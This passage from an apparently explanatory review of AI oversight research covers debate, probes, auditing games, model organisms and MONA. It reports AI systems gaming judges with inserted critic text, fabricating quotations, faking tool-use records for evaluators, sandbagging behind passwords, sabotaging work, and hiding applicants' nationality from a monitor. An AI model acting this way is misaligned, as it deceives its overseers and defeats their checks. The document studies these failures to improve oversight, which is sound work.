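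The gain is real, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the evidence for this is weak because the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was far from statistically significant.

More judges can help if their mistakes are independent. In the experiments, weighted voting in small groups raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. Similarly, *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three small language models was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

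People share mistakes too, and a debater can exploit them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, needless jargon, fallacious reasoning or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person.

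The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary rhetoric. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged from the version without tricks, so nobody pointed out the manipulation. A trained opponent might learn to point it out, or might learn to use the same tricks.

### Training against an opponent

An AI judge, like a reward model, can become less accurate as training goes on. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the score. In this study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored a stronger Gemini model's solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained directly on correctness.

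In the baseline, the model quickly learned to fool the judge by inserting text written as if by the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained such text. Its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues found with reward models.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer.

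| Source of the training score | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. Accuracy then held steady, which matters more than the two-point gain. Developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training, so they need a method whose accuracy won't fall if they train for too long.

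The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations and bluffed. Giving the solver an extra turn to reply offset much of the damage, although both sides were using persuasive tricks by then.

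This is the most direct evidence that debate can keep an error signal accurate while a model is trained against it. It comes from mathematics problems with definite answers, where a weak judge can still check many of the steps.

### Tasks without clear criteria

Overseers most need help with tasks that lack clear criteria for a correct answer. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike reported that Anthropic had made little progress on hard tasks of this kind, despite concentrating its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. Leike wasn't sure why, but his best guess was that the tasks for which the team had reliable labels didn't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason made little difference.

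That guess leaves open whether the methods would work on tasks where reasoning does help. The later experiments by Elasky, Kenton, Carro, Liu and their colleagues don't answer this question, because they all used questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues call tasks without automatic scoring an important next step.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss plans to have AI agents carry out safety research. They focus on *hard-to-supervise* tasks, on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed, and give two reasons to expect difficulty.

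One objection is that splitting up such a task may produce parts that still depend on flawed judgement. Suppose researchers plant a known flaw in a model and show that a test detects it. An overseer deciding whether a new model is safe then has to judge how relevant that result is. Experts may disagree about this, and they have no record to check that would settle it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research.

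### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Their other objection applies even if people judge every part correctly. Suppose ten studies each provide evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. The theory has a 5% chance of being false, and if it is false, all ten studies are wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher than if their errors were independent. Each study can still have a 10% chance of being wrong, so an overseer who examined them one at a time would see no difference. An eleventh study based on the same theory wouldn't reduce the 5%, but a good test of the theory might.

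In the payments example, combining the parts was simple because the subtotals had to add up, and one false entry made the total false. Here no study contains a mistake for a critic to find, since each study's stated uncertainty is correct. A critic could point out the shared theory, and a sensible judge would become less confident, but this works only if somebody notices the connection. Putting a probability on each study, as the estimator does with sub-claims, isn't enough by itself, because ten figures of 10% are consistent with both cases.

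Comparing the studies in pairs isn't enough either. Suppose three findings are each wrong half the time, and the number of wrong findings is always odd. Any two of them look independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if all three were independent.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this problem worse. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they may miss the same errors. They can also produce far more studies than people have time to compare.

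One proposed way to track how pieces of evidence depend on one another is to diagram them in a Bayesian belief network. Safety engineers already use these networks, but somebody has to know about a dependence to draw it. Another proposal is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to be as informative as possible. Developers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer connections to trace, but a mistake shared across the original research could survive in the condensed version.

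Other proposals would improve human judges or test new oversight methods. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda includes research on how to design evaluations that reduce systematic human error, including errors from limited attention and moral blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can judge reliably, or asking one team to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. Such tests, like the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, cover only mistakes that somebody already knows about.

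## Measuring the model from the inside

Critics, debaters and human judges mostly work from what a model writes and does. If a flawed model and a sound one give the same answers in every test, better judging won't tell them apart. But the computations behind those answers might differ, and developers can record them in full.

When a language model processes text, each layer of the network turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers call these intermediate numbers *activations*. Unlike the weights, the activations change with the prompt, so they may show what the model is doing with a particular request. *Interpretability* is the study of what goes on inside these networks.

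A *probe* is one of the simplest tools for measuring a model from the inside. Researchers might record the activations at one layer during 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 dishonest ones, then fit a weighted sum of those activations that is high for the dishonest answers. They can compute the same sum for any new answer. Probes take little computation to run, but researchers first need a set of answers they know are dishonest.

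Other tools don't need labelled examples of the flaw. The *logit lens* converts activations from the middle of the network into words as if they came from the last layer. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into features that a person can often name, such as "AI regulation". An *activation oracle* is a language model that describes another model's activations in plain language. *Steering* adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations to change what the model does, so it is an actuator.

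### Why look inside

Internal measurements may remain useful for longer than behavioural ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that judging behaviour will get harder as models improve, because their work will become too complex to check and they will get better at appearing aligned in tests. Hubinger sees no similar fundamental reason why overseeing a model's thinking has to get harder. A more capable model may pretend more convincingly in a test, but it isn't clear that it would also be better at not thinking about the pretence. If developers can detect that thinking, they would still have an error signal after behaviour stopped providing one.

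Measuring a model's activations improves observability if they distinguish states that its behaviour doesn't. Hubinger's claim is fairly modest, since there could be a reason for difficulty that he doesn't know about. For example, more capable models might represent their plans in ways that take researchers longer to decipher.

Researchers can have complete access to a network's numbers and still not know what they mean. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) points out that researchers must choose the units in which to describe a network, and that this choice is a hypothesis. One demonstration describes the same computation in two ways, using small networks compiled from known programs that detect the letter A followed by B. If the description includes a unit for the completed pattern, that unit explains the output perfectly. If it includes only the previous letter and the current letter,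 the sum of their separate effects explains about half of the variation, and explaining the rest requires their product. Erramilli also warns that a direction in the activations can change behaviour without representing the concept it appears to control.

Another objection is that a measurement can lose its value when developers train on it, as a flawed reward does. A commenter on Hubinger's post was more optimistic and proposed training against probes, because in an earlier experiment probes had detected deception and kept working when the model was trained against them. That experiment used a flaw that researchers had planted.

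Even without training, a model may tamper with a measurement it knows about. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) cites a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents tried to alter transcripts they believed an evaluator would inspect and succeeded in faking some records of their tool use. The agents showed little interest in changing written reasoning they didn't expect anyone to log. Internal signals may be reliable partly because models haven't yet had reason to interfere with them.

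### Whether better estimates give better control

An internal reading is useful as an error signal only if a more accurate reading leads to a better correction. *Mechanistic Tomography* tests this on a small network trained on symbols from two independent hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols that depend on the current state. One can calculate the exact odds of each hidden state from the symbols so far and check estimates against them. The goal was to control the odds for one process (the target) without changing the odds for the other (the *nuisance*).

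Erramilli built ten estimators of the target, ranging from the exact odds to noisy or crude versions, including one that used only the latest symbol. The network, the target, the controller and the way it edited the activations stayed the same. Control error rose with estimation error (rank correlation 0.95), although a probe sometimes gave slightly better control than the exact odds. Erramilli attributes this to the controller editing the network's own version of the odds, which the probe may follow more closely.

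In a second test, the estimate was the target plus half of the nuisance, and the controller pushed the activations in a correspondingly mixed direction. The mean squared error in the target fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, close to the 3.56 achieved with a clean estimate and direction. But movement in the nuisance rose from 0.037 to 0.079, which anyone monitoring only the target would have missed.

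A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the target is 4 units too high and the nuisance is right, so the mixed reading is 4. The controller moves the target by 2 units for every unit it moves the nuisance, and stops when the reading is zero. The target is then 0.8 too high and the nuisance is 1.6 too low. Similarly, training a model against a deception probe that also responded to expressions of doubt could make the model less deceptive but less willing to admit uncertainty. Erramilli's test changed the estimate and the direction of the push together, so it doesn't show which of them disturbed the nuisance.

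### Knowing which way to push

*ObserverBench* separates estimating the size of an error from choosing the direction of the correction. Each task fixes the model, the available information, the permitted actions, the rule for choosing between them, the test cases and the penalty for mistakes. Any difference in results should then come from the researcher's changes to the estimate, the direction or both.

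For a linear system with one fixed direction of editing, Erramilli derives an exact formula for the error that remains. Let ê be the error that the observer reports at the start, and let p be the fraction of the reported error that survives each step. Let m be the amount by which the target's true value exceeds the estimate at the start. Finally, let ρ measure how much more strongly the target responds to an edit than the observer expects, as a fraction of the expected response. After n steps,

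true error = pⁿê − m − ρ(1 − pⁿ)ê.

If p is between −1 and 1, the reported error shrinks towards zero, but the true error may not. With ê = 1 and m = 0, the estimate is exactly right at the start. If the target then responds half as strongly as expected, ρ is −0.5, and the true error settles at 0.5 while the reported error goes to zero. If each edit moves the target by the expected amount in the wrong direction, ρ is −2, and the true error doubles to 2 while the reported error still goes to zero.

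A probe might correctly detect that a model is deceptive without showing developers which weight changes would make it honest. An update that lowers the probe's reading could leave the deception in place. In the linear case, however, the probe needs to match the quantity it is meant to measure only at the model's starting point and along the directions in which the permitted edits can move the model.

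Real networks aren't linear, so Erramilli tested the formula on 12 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.952 with the actual final error. The target depended on two features and on their combination. An observer that included the combination reduced the total error by 29.0%, but it supplied both a better estimate and a better direction. When Erramilli paired one observer's estimate with another's direction, the loop was unstable in 10 of the 12 networks.

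Better predictions also don't guarantee that the controller will pick a better edit from a list. GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to" with "Bob". The controller had to switch off a set of the model's components to lower its preference for Bob over Alice by a chosen amount. Allowing for interactions between groups of components cut the error in predicting average effects by 18.8%, but did not reliably improve the chosen edits. An edit that lowers the preference by 1 on every prompt has the same average effect as one that alternates between lowering it by 0 and by 2, but only the first meets a target of 1 on each prompt.

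Erramilli then had the observer predict the cost of each edit directly. This reduced the actual cost by 18.5% compared with predicting averages, and by 10.9% compared with leaving the model alone. When the desired change was smaller, the observer's chosen edits had a 46.2% higher cost than leaving the model alone.

A perfect detector can also waste a limited budget for blocking and review. In another task, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, read requests to use files. Half of the requests went beyond what the user had permitted. The controller could block 10% of the requests and send another 10% for review. A probe of the model's activations perfectly separated violations from permitted requests but did not account for how much harm each violation would do.

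| Basis for ranking requests | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| No monitoring | 5.010 |
| Probe | 3.334 |
| Requested action, ignoring permissions | 3.176 |
| Probe × severity | 2.155 |
| Model's own answer × severity | 1.744 |
| True violations and their severity | 1.740 |

The perfect detector did slightly worse than a monitor that ignored permissions. The model's own answer, weighted by severity, came very close to the best possible result, so the probe was unnecessary in this setting, where the model had no incentive to conceal information.

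A test on computer programs with hidden backdoors gives better evidence that a model's activations can contain useful information that its answers leave out. When 1% of programs contained a backdoor and the controller could inspect 2% of them, a probe of Qwen2.5-7B's activations missed 2.65 backdoors on average. The model's own suspicion scores missed 11.85, and a text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe missed 9.05. But the programs came from a stored dataset, so the probe measured faults in someone else's work rather than the model's own aims.

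The best place to take the reading also changed between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe worked best when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. For Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, it worked best next to a request for a verdict. On Qwen3.5-9B, the probe that had worked best on the older model's activations missed 6.6 backdoors, while the alternative missed about 2.0. Developers may therefore have to recalibrate their probes as training changes a model. None of the attacks adapted to the monitor, so the results don't show how well the probes would work against a model that had information about them.

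### Planting flaws to test the detectors

Erramilli could count missed backdoors because the dataset recorded which programs had them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that the truth about flaws that arise by themselves is often unknown. Researchers therefore build *model organisms*, models with a deliberately planted flaw, so that they can check their methods against a known answer. In an *auditing game*, auditors have to find the flaw without knowing what the researchers planted.

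*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human auditing teams found a model's hidden objective in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues. The model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Anthropic researchers later gave the challenge to an AI agent, which also found the objective, as they describe in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Another of their agents found seven of ten planted quirks but had trouble with subtle ones such as self-promotion, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.

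Auditors did much worse when another team tried to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests. A red team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two underperforming models. Probes detected deception in one of the underperforming models, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them.

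In a second phase, the auditors could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it hard to tell which ones had been hiding something. In this case, underperformance was easier to correct than to detect, because training on correct answers helps whether or not a model was underperforming. This method requires a correct answer to train on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to fix than models that underperform without having been trained to.

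Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to evade the audit, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but left it out when summarising about 2,100 of them. The person found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The audit relied on behaviour, so it is evidence that careful testing can catch models that make little effort to hide.

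*AuditBench* compares internal and external tools more directly. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour in through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, examined each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

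The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0% without using activations. Internal tools helped most on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Across all the tools, success averaged 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest.

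Part of the problem was that the investigator used its evidence badly. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. In their most favourable example, sparse autoencoders helped the investigator find a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1 of 16, but two text-only tools found it in 15 of 16. A stronger investigator might use the internal evidence better, but these experiments give little sign that looking inside a model reveals planted flaws that good questioning would miss.

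Planted flaws can also show how large an error has to be before auditors notice it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes flaws planted in models that predict patients' outcomes. In all three attempts, a language model found a reversed effect of age that changed 96% of predictions. It missed another reversal all three times, although a script caught it. That reversal changed 18% of predictions, and by a smaller average amount.

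### Whether natural flaws look like planted ones

A high score on planted flaws is reassuring only if the detector also works on flaws that arise naturally. Suppose 2% of models have a serious natural flaw, and a detector finds 90% of planted flaws while wrongly flagging 5% of sound models. If it also finds 90% of natural flaws, a model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of being flawed. If it finds only 30% of them, the chance is about 1.5%, not much lower than the 2% before the test. Auditing games measure the detection rate for planted flaws, but nobody knows the rate for natural ones.

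Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations, whereas a natural flaw might be more diffuse. But planted flaws can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that when a red team trains a behaviour in directly, the model doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so auditors can't catch it by reading the model's reasoning. If a model arrived at the same behaviour through its own planning, its written reasoning might reveal it.

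The method used to plant a rule can also damage the model and change what internal tools find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models trained on hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. The models followed their rules, but their conversation scores averaged only 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. Retraining them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers repaired much of the damage. The logit lens also tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, it again worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

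A tool may therefore work better than a poor result on a damaged model indicates. Other planting methods can make an internal tool look better than it is. In one case, training on documents left traces of the planted behaviour in the activations even when the model was processing unrelated text. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism still resembles the original in knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations, and suggest moving its weights part of the way back towards the original. These steps would make planted flaws more realistic, but a model can resemble the original in all those respects and still have a flaw unlike any that training would produce naturally.

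Some experiments come closer to natural flaws by letting the bad behaviour emerge from training examples that don't contain it. For one model organism in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, every training example shows a user giving a correct answer and the model confirming it. The trained model also confirms incorrect answers. Researchers still know which flaw to look for, so testing a detector developed on directly planted flaws against flaws like this would give some direct evidence about whether it transfers.

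Developers could also run their detectors on old models with known natural flaws, such as the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. A detector that missed those flaws would probably miss others like them. But people discovered the flattery from the model's behaviour, and developers most need internal measurements for flaws that behaviour doesn't reveal.

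## Errors that show up too late or are too dangerous to wait for

An accurate detector is of little use if its readings arrive after the damage is done. In the heated room example, the occupants could read the temperature immediately, and the open window lowered it by a fixed 5 degrees. Control is much harder when the readings are delayed and the error keeps growing.

### Correcting with an old measurement

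Suppose a chatbot flatters its users too much, and the error grows by half in each round of training unless developers correct it. An error of 10 points now would become 15 in the next round. Developers who can measure the current error can subtract 1.5 times its value, or 15 points, and eliminate the error in one round.

Now suppose the measurement takes a whole round, so the developers know only the previous round's error. They keep the same rule and subtract 1.5 times the latest value they have. If e(t) is the error in round t, then

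e(t+1) = 1.5e(t) − 1.5e(t−1).

The error starts at 10 and rises to 15 because the developers have no earlier reading to act on. It then goes to 7.5, −11.3, −28.1, −25.3, 4.2 and 44.3. A negative error means the chatbot has become too harsh. When the error is 7.5, the developers subtract 22.5 because their last reading was 15. The swings grow by about 22% a round on average.

A gentler correction restores stability. If the developers subtract 0.7 times the previous value, the error goes from 10 to 15, 15.5, 12.8, 8.3, 3.5 and −0.6, overshoots to about −4.5, and then dies away. Any factor between 0.5 and 1 stabilizes the error. Below 0.5 the correction is too weak to stop the growth, and above 1 the swings get larger. Because of the delay, the error still rises by more than half before it falls, and it takes many rounds to settle.

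If the error doubles each round, no fixed factor applied to the previous value can control it, because the factor would have to be above 1 to keep up with the growth and below 1 to stop the swings from growing. With a factor of exactly 1, the error goes from 10 to 20, 30, 40 and so on.

The developers could do better by calculating the current error from the old error, its growth rate and the amount they have subtracted since, and then correcting the current error instead. This works even for an error that doubles each round, but only if their model of its growth is accurate enough. If they believe that the error grows by 80% a round when it really doubles, it still shrinks toward zero. If they believe that it grows by 50%, it ends up growing by about 15% a round.

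*Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for systems whose errors grow continuously: the growth rate multiplied by the delay should stay below 0.33. An uncorrected error then grows by less than about 40% during the delay. A person balancing a stick reacts after about 0.07 seconds, which is fast enough only if the stick is longer than half a metre. A camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance a stick of about 4 centimetres. Engineers can often shorten a delay by moving or adding sensors, but they have to redesign the system to change how fast the errors grow.

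### Whether developers can simply pause

Developers can pause training while they think, which nobody can do with a falling stick. In the example, the chatbot's error grows only during training. If developers wait for each measurement before starting the next round, the measurement is never out of date, and subtracting 1.5 times its value removes the error even if the test takes a year. Pausing is a good way to handle delay as long as the error stays the same during the pause and the evidence keeps arriving.

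The error may change if people are already using the model. They may come to rely on its bad advice, or publish text it wrote, which later models then learn from. Developers could withdraw the model, but some kinds of evidence come only from use. For example, researchers can't discover a drug's ten-year side effects unless some people take it, and a trial small enough to be safe may be too small to reveal the problem. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Even if a trial would reveal the problem, five rounds of development with a ten-year trial in each would take 50 years.

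The harm from leaded petrol appeared slowly. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* cites it as a problem that no laboratory test would have revealed, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large scale. Manufacturers began adding lead to petrol in 1922, which made engines run more smoothly. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, describe an early warning at a New Jersey refinery, where lead poisoned a group of workers and killed five. Production paused only briefly.

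That pause couldn't have revealed the slower harm to the public. According to Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, nobody before the 1940s could measure lead in small enough quantities to understand its effects on health. In 1979, Herbert Needleman showed that children with more lead in their teeth learned less well in class. The United States had already begun to remove lead from petrol in 1975, partly because it was ruining the catalytic converters that new cars needed, and that damage was quicker to prove than the harm to people.

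Removing lead from petrol worked, and Angrand and colleagues report that average blood lead in the United States fell by more than 90% between 1976 and 1995. But it could not undo the harm to earlier generations of children. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

Although testing failed here, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted the problem in 1925. He warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Mielke confirms that use was nearly universal by 1950. Henderson's warning is easy to pick out now because it came true, but officials in 1925 could not know that it would. They could still have asked for proof of safety before allowing a product whose harms would take decades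 to measure.

### Judging an action before its outcome is known

Developers who train a model to give advice face the same choice on a smaller scale. They can score the advice with *hindsight*, by waiting for the outcome or simulating it, or with *foresight*, by asking an overseer to predict the outcome.

Christiano, who described the problem of informed oversight, has argued that no reinforcement learning system can practically learn from consequences that take 40 years to arrive, so the score for an action has to include the overseer's expectations about its long-term effects. Developers can still carry out the action first and show the overseer its short-term results, but the system's long-term planning will be only roughly as good as the overseer's predictions.

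Christiano also suggests asking the overseer to compare two actions instead of rating each separately. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a cup of coffee today will make Alice happier over the next year. Separate estimates of her happiness with and without the coffee would each have an error far larger than the coffee's effect, so their difference would be mostly noise. A direct comparison lets the overseer ignore everything the two cases have in common.

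The AI system can also influence predictions. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied raters who can't see what will happen next, unlike the raters in Lang and colleagues' work, who couldn't see everything that had already happened. For example, a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution may give a chatbot top marks for saying that a cheap model has it, then discover when the television arrives that it doesn't. Training on those marks rewards the chatbot for the false claim.

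Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation has an AI model simulate what the user does next and how it turns out. The rater sees that outcome before scoring the conversation. The simulator does not assume the chatbot's claims are true, so raising false hopes does not improve the chatbot's score.

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant and course recommendations, with a large language model acting as both user and rater. In the shopping task, the chatbot knew the features of three products and the user had to ask about them. The user's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. If the product had the feature, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.8. The table gives results for a chatbot based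 on Llama-2-7B, a small open model.

| Feedback used in training | User satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility (−1 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that users liked a lot but that left them much worse off. A weaker simulator did nearly as well as a stronger one, which suggests that simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to help.

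The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on a newer small model. Immediately afterwards, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback at 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight at 3.69. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. The immediate ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

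This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when somebody can work out the outcome. In the shopping task, a list of product features shows whether a purchase was a mistake, but no such list exists for the effects of a new drug or an economic policy. A simulator that consistently overrated one kind of product would also train the chatbot to recommend that kind, even though the chatbot couldn't cause the simulator's mistake.

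Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches perfect feedback as the simulated future gets longer. Their bound depends on γ, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. Stopping the simulation after N steps leaves out at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. If γ is 0.9, a simulation of 50 steps misses less than 0.5% of that difference. If γ is 0.99, it may miss 60%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for slow harms, which are the harms that make hindsight feedback attractive.

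### Approval without outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the opposite approach at almost the same time in *MONA* (2025). They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. They focused on multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later payoff.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it, so it can discover such plans without anyone noticing. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an approval score. This score is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it led to. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

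One of their test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then score twice. If this takes 20 extra moves, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learns the trick because it gains 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 points. Under MONA, pushing a box towards the camera loses the agent 0.01 points and earns approval only if the overseer sees a good reason for it, so the agent never learns to do it, even if the overseer doesn't know that the trick exists.

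*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data that the DeepMind team released. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. But the approval came from an exact calculation that real overseers couldn't do. When Heath replaced it with a trained model's approval, the best run also had no cheating, but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has hardly learned the task gives little evidence about whether it would learn to cheat.

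The other two environments used language models. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, which made the program easy to write. It got a higher measured reward than a model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a proper set of tests the researchers had held back.

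In the other, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and almost never triggered the monitor. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

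The cheating came back when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by passing each rewritten application to a separate, fixed model and checking whether that model's decision earned the reward. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the fixed model. Farquhar and colleagues use this result to argue against the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues propose.

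The two sets of experiments can be reconciled because they concern different errors. The shopping chatbot misleads its user in a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent single-step hacks such as telling people what they want to hear. In the loan task, the outcome measure rewards the use of nationality, so letting that measure influence the overseer's approval brings the flaw back. Hindsight is better when an AI system can mislead the overseer more easily than it can exploit the outcome measure, and foresight is better when the reverse is true.

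Better forecasters don't necessarily solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each rewritten application will score. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning the cheating. An accurate forecast would then lead the overseer to approve the hack. The overseer needs to ask whether the plan is good rather than whether it will score well.

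MONA can also make a system less capable. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that top players at first took for a mistake. An overseer judging that move by foresight would have given it a low score, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Success in Go can be measured perfectly, so this loss of capability would not have made the system any safer. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited, and recommended better monitoring first. They gave this advice before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real outside systems.

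### Evidence that is too dangerous to collect

Developers can't wait for the outcome of some errors, because that outcome is the disaster they want to prevent. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues on AISI's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients provides direct feedback but a patient may die, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but the cells may respond differently from people.

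Griffin compares three ways to train an AI system to make money. Developers could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading account, a real trading account, or a whole company by any legal means. Each method tests economic ability more directly than the one before, but carries more financial and legal risk. The risk rises gradually, though, and even a company that tried the last method would probably survive long enough to learn from several attempts. Getting the feedback is therefore fairly safe, though the resulting AI system may not be.

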